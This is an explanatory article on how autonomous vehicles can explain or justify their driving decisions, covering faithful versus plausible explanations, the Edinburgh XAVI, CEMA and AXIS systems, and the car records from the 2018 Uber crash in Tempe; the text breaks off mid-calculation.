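# Self-explaining autonomous vehicles: how a car can justify its decisions, and why fixed rules struggle with exceptions

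## How a driverless car decides, and what counts as explaining a decision

In a driverless car, an automated driving system made up of onboard sensors, computers and software does the driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where the system can drive in any likely situation. Today's robotaxis are at level 4. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes this level as full driving inside a geofenced area. The American robotaxi company Waymo reports in its post *Advice, not control* (2026) that it has 3,000 vehicles and provides more than 400,000 rides a week.

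When a driverless car does something odd in traffic, a passenger may want to know why it braked, or an investigator may want to know why it failed to brake. What could count as an explanation depends on how the system chose the action, so this section begins with how the car makes decisions.

### From sensors to steering

The older way to build an automated driving system is as a chain of separate modules, each passing its result to the next. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists them as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) into a description of the scene, including, for example, a pedestrian, a red light and a solid line on the left. A companion step, localization, works out where the car is on its map. Prediction estimates where moving objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks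 a route and then a trajectory, which is the car's path and speeds for those few seconds. Engineers often write a trajectory as a series of points $(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots$ that the car should reach at set times. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the chain repeats as new data arrives.

A traffic rule can enter at each of these steps, with different effects. A rule about red lights does nothing unless perception reports the colour of the light. Prediction may assume that other drivers follow the rules, for instance that cross traffic will stop at its own red light. In planning, the rule governs the car's own behaviour, and the engineer can write it as a constraint or a penalty. A constraint rules out every trajectory that enters the junction on red, however long the delay. The planner weighs a penalty against delay and discomfort, so a long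 enough delay can outweigh it. Control can still cap the car's speed, but by then the planner has made most of the decision.

The modular design is comparatively easy to debug because an engineer can look at what each component passed on. But as Atakishiyev and colleagues point out, an error in one module becomes an input to the next, and the errors accumulate. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, add that hand-written rules and interfaces often fail in rare or complicated situations.

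An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trained network that turns sensor data into a trajectory. The idea dates back to at least 1988, when ALVINN, a neural network, steered a vehicle along a road using camera and rangefinder images. Such a network has no line of code for "stop at red", so it has to learn the rule in training. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes the two main ways to train one.

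In imitation learning, the training process adjusts the network until its output matches what expert drivers did. A rule then arrives only as a regularity in human driving, along with whatever habits those drivers had of breaking it. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each. Training looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total,

$$R_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r(s_i, a_i),$$

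where $r(s_i, a_i)$ is the reward for taking action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$, and $\gamma$, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. An engineer can put a large negative reward on running a red light. This resembles the planner's cost, with one difference that matters a good deal for explanation: the penalty does its work during training, and on the road nobody can point to the place in the network where it now sits. A company can still add a hand-written check that vetoes some of the network's trajectories, in which case part of the modular design has come back.

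A drawback of the end-to-end design is that its decisions are hard to interpret. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) calls this a significant challenge, and *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* makes the stronger claim that driving models without language offer no principled way to inspect their internal reasoning.

A vision-language-action model is partly a response to that complaint. It takes in camera images and often text, can describe the images in writing, and outputs a trajectory. Hu and colleagues summarize the design as $a_t = H(F(x))$: a large vision-language model $F$ processes the inputs $x$, and a second component $H$ turns the result into the action $a_t$. According to *BLUE* (2026), many of these models generate a scene description or a chain of reasoning before the driving output. When a developer presents that text as the model's reasons, it is a reasoning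 trace.

Rules can still enter a vision-language-action model through training, and now also through written instructions. Someone can type "do not cross a solid line" into the instructions, though Hu and colleagues list following instructions faithfully among the open problems. The rule may also appear in the reasoning trace. Some developers use a slow language model to give guidance and a separate planner to compute the trajectory. An engineer can again write the rule into the planner as a constraint.

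### Explanation and justification

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) defines an explanation broadly, as intelligible information given "as a reason or part of a reason" for an outcome. It also says that automated vehicles should "explain or justify" their decisions, as if either were enough. The word "reason" covers both, but they are worth distinguishing for a car. Here, an explanation is an account of what caused the car to act as it did, and a justification is an account of why the act was right or permitted, whatever caused it.

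Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph when a plastic bag blows across the road. The perception step classifies the bag as a child, and the planner brakes the car to 25 mph. Road works with a temporary limit of 25 mph begin at the same spot, but the perception step missed the sign. The car slowed down because of a false detection. The limit legally required it to slow down, so the limit justifies the decision even though it played no part in causing it.

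Being satisfied with the justification would leave the fault in place, and the car may brake for the next bag on a road with no road works and a lorry close behind. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites an analysis in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in the state from 2018 to 2022. Under the new rules, companies testing such cars must report hard braking on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, together with the type of object "perceived to trigger" it. This requires an explanation in the strict sense, an account of what the system detected, whether or not anything was there.

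An explanation can also give the true cause of a decision without justifying it. Atakishiyev and colleagues (2024) discuss a 35 mph sign that security researchers had altered with a black sticker. A Tesla's driver-assistance system read it as 85, and the car accelerated. "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" would have accurately described why the car sped up, but it would not have justified speeding up.

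### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can also fail by naming the wrong cause. The standard terms for this come from research on language software. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning behind a model's output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. In the earlier example, the car mistook a plastic bag for a child. If its screen read "slowing for road works", the explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. "Slowing for a child" would be faithful, but it would seem absurd to a passenger who can see that the object is a bag.

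Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation seems right does not measure its faithfulness, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also think strict faithfulness is probably out of reach, because any explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses some of it. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Six years later, measuring faithfulness is still an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, whose results vary between tasks and models.

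*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) traces the idea of a plausible explanation to the stories people tell afterward to justify what they did. If developers train a system to produce accounts that people find convincing, it will presumably produce many good justifications, some of which will be false as explanations of its decisions.

It matters where an explanation comes from. One kind is taken directly from the decision process and uses the same quantities that the process used. In a modular car, the log can show which trajectories the planner considered, which constraint ruled out each rejected one, and which detected object was involved. But the log may show that the perception system reported a child without showing why its trained network mistook a plastic bag for one.

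The other kind of explanation is written afterwards by a component that did not make the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns to sound like them, with no guarantee that its explanations are faithful. Omeiza and colleagues describe a driving version in which one network outputs acceleration and changes of course while a video-to-text model writes the reasons. They worry about the data behind such systems because most of the driving datasets contain video of the road but no record of the car's internal state. A model trained on these datasets learns what a reasonable onlooker would say about the footage.

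"Afterwards" here refers to how an account was produced and has little to do with when someone reads it. A planner's log is still a record of the decision process when an investigator opens it a year after a crash. A reasoning trace is harder to classify. The model writes it before the trajectory, so it looks like part of the decision, but coming first does not make it the cause. Only tests can show how far the trajectory depends on the words in the trace.

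### Who asks, and for what

Omeiza and colleagues sort the questions people ask a car by their form. "Why did you do that?" is a request for the cause. "Why did you not do the other thing?" is a request for a contrastive explanation of why the car did one thing rather than another. "What would you do if...?" is about a counterfactual, a changed version of the situation. Counterfactuals can also reveal causes. If the model's output switches from "stop" to "go" when someone erases a pedestrian from the image, the car was stopping for the pedestrian.

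Passengers mostly need a short explanation in ordinary words, early enough to be useful. If the car is about to hand over control or is doing something dangerous, they may need it within seconds, or even sooner. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers mainly need to know what the car will do next, and they may have to learn this from a light or display on the outside of the vehicle. Engineers need a detailed explanation. To debug the car, they need to know about the false detection, and a reassuring sentence about road works would be worse than no explanation.

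Investigators arrive after a crash and may have no witnesses. Omeiza and colleagues use the Molly problem, a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. A girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when a self-driving car with nobody in it hits her, and nobody sees it happen. The car's records, including what it detected and which signs and rules it acted on, may be most of the evidence. An explanation that misrepresents how the car made its decision would lead investigators to look for the wrong fault.

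A court also needs to know the cause, and it needs a justification too, because it must decide whether the conduct met a legal standard and, if not, who is responsible. Confusing the cause with the justification is most dangerous in court. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation is the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning may be the worst case in this situation.

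A police officer at the roadside gets little explanation when a driverless car commits a moving violation. Officers in California can now issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, under rules set out in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). According to the California State Assembly paper, the notice identifies the car, the time and place and the alleged violation, and confirms that the automated system was engaged. The DMV may then request video and data on speed, acceleration, braking and steering. These records establish what the car did, but finding out why takes further work.

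### Exceptions, and the person a car can ask

Many of the hardest "why" questions arise when a car breaks a rule, or follows one that any sensible driver would have broken. An exception is a situation in which a rule's conditions are met but the rule should not be followed.

When a police officer stands in a junction and waves traffic through a red light, the driver should go, despite the usual rule to stop. Traffic codes generally rank the officer above the signal, so the law is clear enough. The difficulty is perception, because the system has to distinguish the officer from other people in bright jackets and interpret the gesture. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) lists obeying a crossing guard among the common situations its cars handle by themselves.

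Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the lane beside a solid line that traffic may not cross, and nobody is there to wave the car on. A human driver waits a moment, checks for oncoming traffic and goes round, often without knowing whether the traffic code allows it. A planner that treats the line as a constraint will keep the car behind the van until the van moves. If the planner only penalises crossing the line, the car can pass, but the engineer must set the penalty low enough for the car to pass a parked van and high enough to stop it crossing to pass a slow cyclist. An end-to-end model may have learned to go round from drivers who did so, but with nothing in the examples to distinguish justified crossings from impatient ones.

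The obvious way to handle exceptions is to write them into the rule, as legislators do. California bars heavy automated trucks from many local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, unless first responders direct them there or there is a designated detour. The California State Assembly paper ends its summary of these exceptions with "other limited circumstances", a catch-all of the kind that tends to end such lists.

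Exceptions also make faithfulness matter more. A car might cross the solid line because its planner determined that the van was stationary and the road was clear, or because its perception step missed the line. The manoeuvre would look the same to a bystander in either case, and the same justification would fit both.

When the system cannot resolve a scene, it may be able to ask a person. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance as information or advice given to a vehicle, its occupants or other road users from beyond line of sight. The definition excludes the driving task and any immediate safety-critical intervention. A Waymo car sends a question, such as which lane an odd arrangement of traffic cones is meant to close. The assistant looks at the camera feeds and answers, and in the most complex scenes can propose a path. The company says the system may reject the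 advice. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, or one for roughly every 43 vehicles.

How often driverless cars request remote assistance is unknown. US Senator Edward J. Markey launched an inquiry in February 2026, and all seven companies covered in his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, declined to give a figure. Tesla told the inquiry that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, which is remote driving rather than assistance under BSI's definition.

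When a car relies on a remote assistant, some of the causes of its decision lie outside the car. The inquiry's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo vehicle had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. A log of the car's own computations would contain only part of the reason, so a faithful explanation would also have to include the question the car sent and the assistant's answer.

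## Answering a passenger who asks why

An investigator may be content with a log of the car's computations and its exchange with a remote assistant, but a passenger wants an answer in a sentence or two and often has a follow-up question. Researchers building systems to give such answers have mostly started from how people explain things to one another. Psychologists have studied this at length, including how often people are wrong about their own reasons.

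### How people explain

People explain things to themselves as well as to others. In *Self-Explanations* (1989), the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud while they studied worked examples of mechanics problems, then gave them problems to solve. The four students who did best had stopped to work out why a step in an example was there and when it would apply much more often than the four who did worst. They were also better at noticing what they hadn't understood.

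The team had eight students and did not control who explained, so it could not tell whether explaining helped or whether stronger students simply did more of it. Chi and three colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994). They asked 14 eighth-grade students to explain each sentence of a text on the human circulatory system to themselves as they read. Another 10 students read the text twice without being asked to explain it. Test scores rose by 32% in the group that explained and by 22% in the group that reread. All the students who explained the most ended up with a correct picture of how blood circulates, but many of the others did not.

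In these studies, the people who benefited were those doing the explaining, who had to fill gaps in the text. A passenger who gets a ready-made explanation from a car does none of that work. Researchers have since tested in a real car whether such explanations help people predict what it will do.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research on how people explain things to each other. He found that everyday explanations are contrastive. A passenger who asks "Why did you change lanes?" usually has an alternative in mind, such as braking or staying behind the car in front, and a good answer depends on which one. Everyday explanations are also selective. A lane change has many causes, including the width of the road and the working of the steering motor, but people mention only one or two, depending on what the listener already knows.

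The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in *Conversational Processes and Causal Explanation* (1990) that explaining is a kind of conversation and follows the rules of one. The speaker should tell the truth, keep to the point and give as much information as the listener needs, but no more. "Because the front wheels turned left" is true but useless to a passenger who asks why the car changed lanes. On this view, follow-up questions matter because they let the speaker keep the first answer short.

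People's explanations are a less reliable guide to where the content of a car's explanations should come from. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often answer such questions by working out what a sensible reason would be, much as an onlooker would. Their answers are plausible, but they are faithful to the real cause only by luck.

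So an engineer can reasonably copy the form of human explanations, with their contrasts, omissions and follow-ups, but it would be a mistake to copy how people arrive at their reasons. A car has an advantage over the shoppers, because an engineer can rerun its planner with one vehicle removed and see whether the car still changes lanes.

### The wording of driving explanations

In *X-Blocks*, Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how people phrase reasons for driving actions, using 16,392 explanations from Berkeley DeepDrive-X, a collection of dashcam videos from cars with human drivers. Online workers who had passed a test on US driving rules watched the videos and wrote down what the car did and why, as a driving instructor might. The explanations averaged 13.8 words.

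The team sorted the explanations into 32 categories of driving situation, including pedestrian interaction, merging and bad weather. Two language models from OpenAI's GPT family labelled each explanation, and the team used a third when their labels differed. The headline accuracy of 91.45% covers only explanations that two human experts had independently labelled the same way. Accuracy was 60.22% on those where the experts had disagreed and then settled on a label in a meeting. Many explanations give more than one reason, and it is often unclear which is the main one.

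The sentences vary little. Most name the car, give a verb and any object or direction, and often end with a cause. Explanations of turns and merges use verbs of motion and mention places, while those about signs and speed limits tend to use verbs of stopping or waiting. Sentences are longer when a driver plans ahead, for instance to overtake, but a swerve around an obstacle usually gets a single short clause. Zadeh and colleagues conclude that a car could manage with a small stock of sentence templates, which would also be easier to check than free text.

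One example of an explanation is "The car turns left at the intersection because the light is green." The green light explains why the car went instead of waiting, but it doesn't tell a passenger why the car turned left instead of going straight. The light also justifies the turn by permitting it.

The workers were onlookers who could not ask the drivers for their reasons, so their explanations are useful as examples of wording but unreliable about why the drivers acted. Much of the collection covers following traffic, obeying signals and keeping to speed limits, while road closures and altered traffic patterns are rare. A driver at a closure often has to depart from the usual rule, so the collection probably has few examples of how to explain an exception.

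### Reading reasons off a planner's search

Researchers at the University of Edinburgh have tried to draw the causes in an explanation from the car's planner and use templates only for the wording. In *Cars that Explain*, an essay on the project, a hypothetical commuter's car stops abruptly for no visible reason. When the commuter asks why, the car plays a recording of a small child chasing a ball towards it. According to the essay, explanations should be causal, fitted to the listener and, above all, faithful to the process they describe.

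*A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first working version, XAVI (eXplainable Autonomous Vehicle Intelligence). It was built on an existing planner called IGP2. In the paper's main example, the car is in the right-hand lane when another vehicle, vehicle 1, cuts in from the left and slows down, which makes sense if vehicle 1 is about to turn right at the junction ahead. The car then moves to the left lane.

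IGP2 reaches that decision by simulation. It first estimates where each nearby vehicle is heading and which trajectories it might take. Then it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures. In each run, the planner draws one trajectory for every other vehicle, tries a sequence of actions for the car, such as "change left, then continue", and scores the result for travel time, comfort and collisions. After many runs, it picks the sequence that scored best overall.

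XAVI keeps the counts from this search and arranges them as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. The goals of other vehicles affect their trajectories, which affect the car's actions, which affect the scores and the outcome. When a passenger asks why the car changed lanes instead of going straight, XAVI treats "continue straight" as the counterfactual action $\omega_{CF}$ and the lane change as the factual one, $\omega_F$. It looks up the most likely outcome of going straight, then compares the expected scores $R$ of the two:

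$$\Delta R = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \omega_F] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \omega_{CF}].$$

The component with the largest difference, here travel time, comes first in the answer. XAVI also needs a cause. For each other vehicle $i$, and each goal $g$ and trajectory $s$ it might have, XAVI computes

$$D^i_{g,s} = \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\,\log_2 \frac{p(\omega)}{p(\omega \mid g, s)},$$

where $p(\omega)$ is the probability of the car's action sequence $\omega$ across the whole search, and $p(\omega \mid g,s)$ is its probability when vehicle $i$ behaves in that way. A small value means that the car's plan fits that behaviour well, so XAVI mentions it first. If the value is the same for everything a vehicle might do, XAVI leaves that vehicle out.

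A small grammar turns the results into a sentence of the form "if the car had done this, then that would have happened, because...", with hedging words based on the probabilities. In the example, the answer is that going straight would likely have been slower because vehicle 1 "probably changes right then exits right".

Gyevnar and colleagues tested XAVI in two simulated scenarios, running each ten times with varied starting positions and speeds, and compared its explanations with those of IGP2's designers. They did not test it on passengers. XAVI mostly identified the same reasons as the designers, and when the two vehicles started close together, it also identified that going straight could have ended in a collision.

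Some of XAVI's sentences were wrong. In the second scenario, the car needs to turn right to reach its goal. Asked what would have happened if it had turned left, XAVI answered that it would not have reached its goal "because vehicle 1 likely turns left". The car would actually have missed its goal because the goal was in the other direction. The missed goal and vehicle 1's likely turn both come from the planner's records, but the "because" does not. The formula for $D$ finds vehicles that influence the car's choice of action, and the grammar presents them as the cause of the outcome.

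The formula also fails when the planner predicts only one possible future for a vehicle, because $D$ is then zero whether or not the vehicle mattered. The team suggested removing each vehicle in turn and planning again, but thought this might take too much computing. They also acknowledged that the explanations might not be fully faithful to the planner's search. XAVI uses the search's own numbers but leaves out some of its workings, such as how the planner updates the value of each action, and the team had no proof that it keeps everything important.

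### Replaying the last few seconds

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the successor, CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems). CEMA only needs a model that can simulate how the traffic might continue from a given moment, so it does not have to look inside the planner's search. It goes back to a point before the car acted, simulates the scene many times from there, and checks what tends to accompany the action. This approach comes from a psychological theory that people pick causes by imagining alternatives close to what really happened and selecting whatever correlates most strongly with the outcome.

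CEMA receives each question as a form that lists the question type ("why", "what if" or "what"), the vehicle, the tense, the action and the time of asking. "Why will you change lanes?" becomes a why-question about a future lane change by the car. CEMA uses the tense to narrow down which part of the trajectory to search, then picks the matching action closest to the present. It treats "Why did you not turn right?" as a what-if question about a right turn. The researchers filled in the forms by hand, so CEMA does not yet handle the vagueness of real speech.

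CEMA then rolls the scene back by a few seconds. It goes back to just before the lane change to find out what the car stood to gain. It goes back further, to the start of the car's previous action, to find out how other vehicles influenced the car, because those vehicles need time to behave differently.

**The alternatives.** From that point CEMA simulates 100 continuations. In each, the other vehicles follow goals and trajectories drawn at random from the planner's predictions, and the planner decides how the car responds. Some possibilities have a predicted probability near zero and would almost never come up, so CEMA first evens out the odds. If there are $d$ possibilities with probabilities $\theta_i$, it uses

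$$\phi_i = \frac{\theta_i + \alpha}{1 + d\alpha},$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$. Suppose the planner thinks vehicle 1 will turn right with probability 0.9, go straight with probability 0.1 and stop with probability 0. The adjusted figures are about 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08. The last possibility now turns up in roughly 8 runs out of 100, which gives CEMA something to compare.

**The ranking.** CEMA marks each run with $y = 1$ if the car changed lanes and $y = 0$ if it did not. For the car's own aims, it subtracts the average scores in one group from those in the other:

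$$w = \mathbb{E}[r \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid y=0].$$

If the car averaged 12 seconds in the runs with a lane change and 17 seconds in the rest, the difference in travel time is 5 seconds. If neither group had any collisions, the difference for collisions is zero, and the answer does not mention safety. CEMA ranks the components by the size of the difference, so the order depends partly on how the engineers scaled seconds relative to other units, such as those of acceleration.

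To assess how other vehicles influenced the decision, CEMA describes each run with yes-or-no features, such as "vehicle 1 slows down" or "vehicle 1 is slower than us". It treats the period before the lane change separately from the period from then on, because the same feature can have opposite effects at different times. It then fits a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts a yes-or-no result, here whether the car changes lanes. CEMA ranks features with large positive weights high because they make the lane change more likely.

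SimpleNLG, a program that builds grammatical sentences from a given subject, verb and object, puts the top causes into words. The team avoided neural text generators because they had too little annotated data and such generators produce made-up statements.

The weights measure association across the simulated runs. If vehicle 1 slows down in exactly the runs where it turns right, the regression cannot separate the effects of the two on the planner. The simulations also start from the scene as the system perceived it. In the tests, CEMA had the true positions of all vehicles. If a real car mistook a plastic bag for a child, every simulated run would presumably contain the child, so CEMA would name the child as the cause and its explanation would not reveal the mistake.

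### A lane change and three follow-up questions

Gyevnar and colleagues illustrate this with the lane-change scenario. The passenger sees on a display that the car plans to move left and asks why. CEMA answers, "It will decrease the time to goal," based on the comparison of scores. When the passenger asks why it would be quicker, CEMA uses the regression to answer that vehicle 1 will be slower than the car. The passenger then asks why vehicle 1 will be slower, and CEMA answers that the vehicle will decelerate and turn right.

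The passenger's last question is what would have happened if vehicle 1 had not changed lanes earlier. CEMA looks for simulated runs in which vehicle 1 stayed in its lane, and answers "We would've gone straight." This is the easiest of the four answers to check, because anyone with the simulator can keep vehicle 1 in its lane and see what the planner does.

Each answer is short, and the passenger decides how far to go. This is close to what Hilton described.

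In another, less comfortable dialogue, the car is turning right onto a main road, where it has to give way. A vehicle coming from the left has stopped for oncoming traffic while waiting to turn left, and the car uses the gap to pull out without stopping. When the passenger asks why it did not stop to give way, CEMA answers that stopping would have increased the time to the goal. The passenger then asks whether not stopping could have caused a collision, and CEMA answers that it would not have.

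This may well be right as an explanation, but it is a poor justification. The planner's scores cover acceleration, collisions, travel time and reaching the goal, but not traffic rules. CEMA therefore cannot cite obeying one as the car's aim, even if the passenger really wanted to know whether the car was allowed to go. The assurance about collisions also depends on the planner's predictions. If the planner was wrong about what the stopped vehicle would do, the simulated runs are likely to be wrong in the same way.

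### How people rated the answers

To compare CEMA's explanations with human ones, Gyevnar and colleagues showed animated videos of the scenarios to 54 people in the United States and asked them to explain the car's behaviour in their own words. They collected 408 explanations of the four scenarios used with CEMA, removed empty or obviously wrong ones, and chose 25 good ones for each scenario. Then 200 other people watched the videos and rated these explanations, mixed with CEMA's, on a five-point scale. Half of the raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold, with a note that they came from the car.

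According to the study's main text, CEMA's explanations did significantly better than the human ones when raters did not know which was which. The statistical tables in the appendix do not support this. For raters with no experience of automated cars, the estimates without the bold type are 3.09 for CEMA and 3.10 for people, and with it they are 3.31 and 3.15. The overall difference between CEMA and people is not statistically significant ($p = 0.21$). The safer conclusion is that lay readers found CEMA's sentences about as good as well-chosen sentences by other lay people, which is still a respectable result for a program with a fixed grammar.

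The effect on trust was small. Half of the participants answered nine questions about self-driving cars before seeing any explanations, and half answered them afterwards. Those who answered afterwards gave ratings 0.11 points higher. Their agreement that such cars' decisions are predictable was 3.33, compared with 3.10 in the other group, and their agreement that they are reliable was 2.32, compared with 2.30. Several participants commented that they would like the car to drive more cautiously, and explaining a decision to them cannot make them like it.

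These ratings measure only plausibility. Other tests provide evidence that CEMA finds the real causes. The causes it identified agreed with the explanations IGP2's designers gave in all four scenarios. Those causes also stayed the same when the team added traffic, up to 20 vehicles in the lane-change scenario, which gave CEMA 180 features to choose from. But four scenarios is a small sample, and all of them used a planner that the same university had designed to be easy to interpret.

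### Letting a language model run the tests

In AXIS, the Edinburgh group's later system, a language model chooses which tests to run. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, connect the model to a driving simulator and give it four commands, which add a vehicle, remove one, make one act differently, or look up what one was doing at a given time. The model drafts an explanation after each test and can run up to ten tests before writing the final version.

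Removing a vehicle is the check that the team had thought might take too much computation for XAVI. Forcing vehicle 1 to slow down without turning also avoids the problem with correlated features, because it separates slowing from turning. In the lane-change scenario, according to one model's output, the car stayed in its lane both when vehicle 1 did not cut in and when vehicle 1 was absent.

The group tested five language models on ten scenarios. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored their explanations by comparing them with an expert's. The five models' scores for correctness rose by between 0.23 and 0.64 points on a five-point scale when they had access to the simulator. Claude also used each explanation to predict the car's goal and next action. Its predictions of the goal improved for four of the five models, while its predictions of the next action improved for two and got worse for three.

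The gains may be somewhat overstated. The group counted AXIS's best-scoring draft from all the rounds but gave the models without a simulator only one attempt. No people took part, and the scoring model marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which Gyevnár and colleagues note people may well consider superfluous. Its scores therefore may not reflect how passengers would judge the explanations.

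AXIS also brings back a risk that the fixed grammar avoided. The tests are real, but a language model interprets the results. One model, Llama, sometimes removed a vehicle unrelated to its earlier tests and then based its explanation on that result alone.

### Questioning a model that watches the road

All three Edinburgh systems depend on a simulator that can replay the car's decision. Someone can also ask a model that has only seen the video. Atakishiyev (2024), in *Development of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on five traffic scenes with LLaVA, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images. LLaVA seemed to explain the scenes correctly when asked ordinary questions, giving the right action and cause. It failed to give factual explanations when asked adversarial questions, which try to mislead the model.

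Five scenes is a small sample, and newer models are much stronger than LLaVA, but passengers will ask misleading questions without meaning to. Someone who looks up from a phone may ask why the car braked for a dog when it actually braked for a red light, and the car should correct them. CEMA has some protection against accepting a false premise, because it must find the action in the car's recorded trajectory before explaining it. A model that writes fluent text about a video can accept the passenger's claim that there was a dog.

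Follow-up questions can catch some of these errors by exposing contradictions and omissions. Suppose a car has stopped at a crossing and the model gives a pedestrian as the reason. The passenger could ask a contrastive question, such as why the car stopped instead of slowing down. If the answer is that the pedestrian was still on the pavement, the first explanation looks doubtful. The passenger could also ask a counterfactual question, such as what the car would have done without the pedestrian. If the answer is that it would have stopped anyway for the red light, the first explanation was at best incomplete.

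Gyevnar and colleagues tried this kind of exchange in 2023 with ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, after describing their scenarios to it in words. It suggested that the car had changed lanes to avoid a collision. Asked for other possible reasons, it offered four more, including a pothole and the driver's personal preference. In a roundabout scenario, it insisted that entering was unsafe, then accepted that it might be safe after the researchers pointed out that the other vehicle was slowing down to leave. It was right about two of the four scenarios. A current model would probably do better, but without access to the planner it would still be guessing at the car's reasons, even when answering further questions.

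Questioning a model is less useful when its answers are consistent but wrong. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Explainability of Large Language Models* that it remains unclear whether a language model's output is faithful to the reasoning it sets out. The same is true of its follow-up answers. A model's answer that the car would have driven on without the pedestrian may be based only on what cars generally do. To find out whether the answer is true of this car, an engineer has to rerun the driving system with the pedestrian erased.

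## The 2018 Tempe crash and a car whose parts explain themselves

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, and investigators relied heavily on the car's own records to explain her death. The public broadcaster KPBS (2019) reported that the car's software never recognised her as a pedestrian crossing the road. The details are in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

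### The last six seconds

Just before 10 p.m., Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. The car approaching her was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The car's records give this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
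|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
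| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering round no longer possible; system holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; system starts a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | Operator takes the wheel |

The system used the labels to predict where an object would go. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It had no such assumption for an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary. The system also used an object's past positions, but it discarded them whenever the label changed. As a result, each time it relabelled the woman walking steadily across the road, it treated her as a newly detected object.

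At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the system had kept the same label long enough to have some history of her positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. Labelling her as a pedestrian might have helped. The NTSB report states that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers, although the system could sometimes predict a crossing away from a crosswalk, only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian and used their observed speed.

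### One second without braking

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. The system then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

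After the delay, the system would brake up to its limit only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much the delay mattered. At 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs

$$\frac{19.3^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 27 \text{ metres}$$

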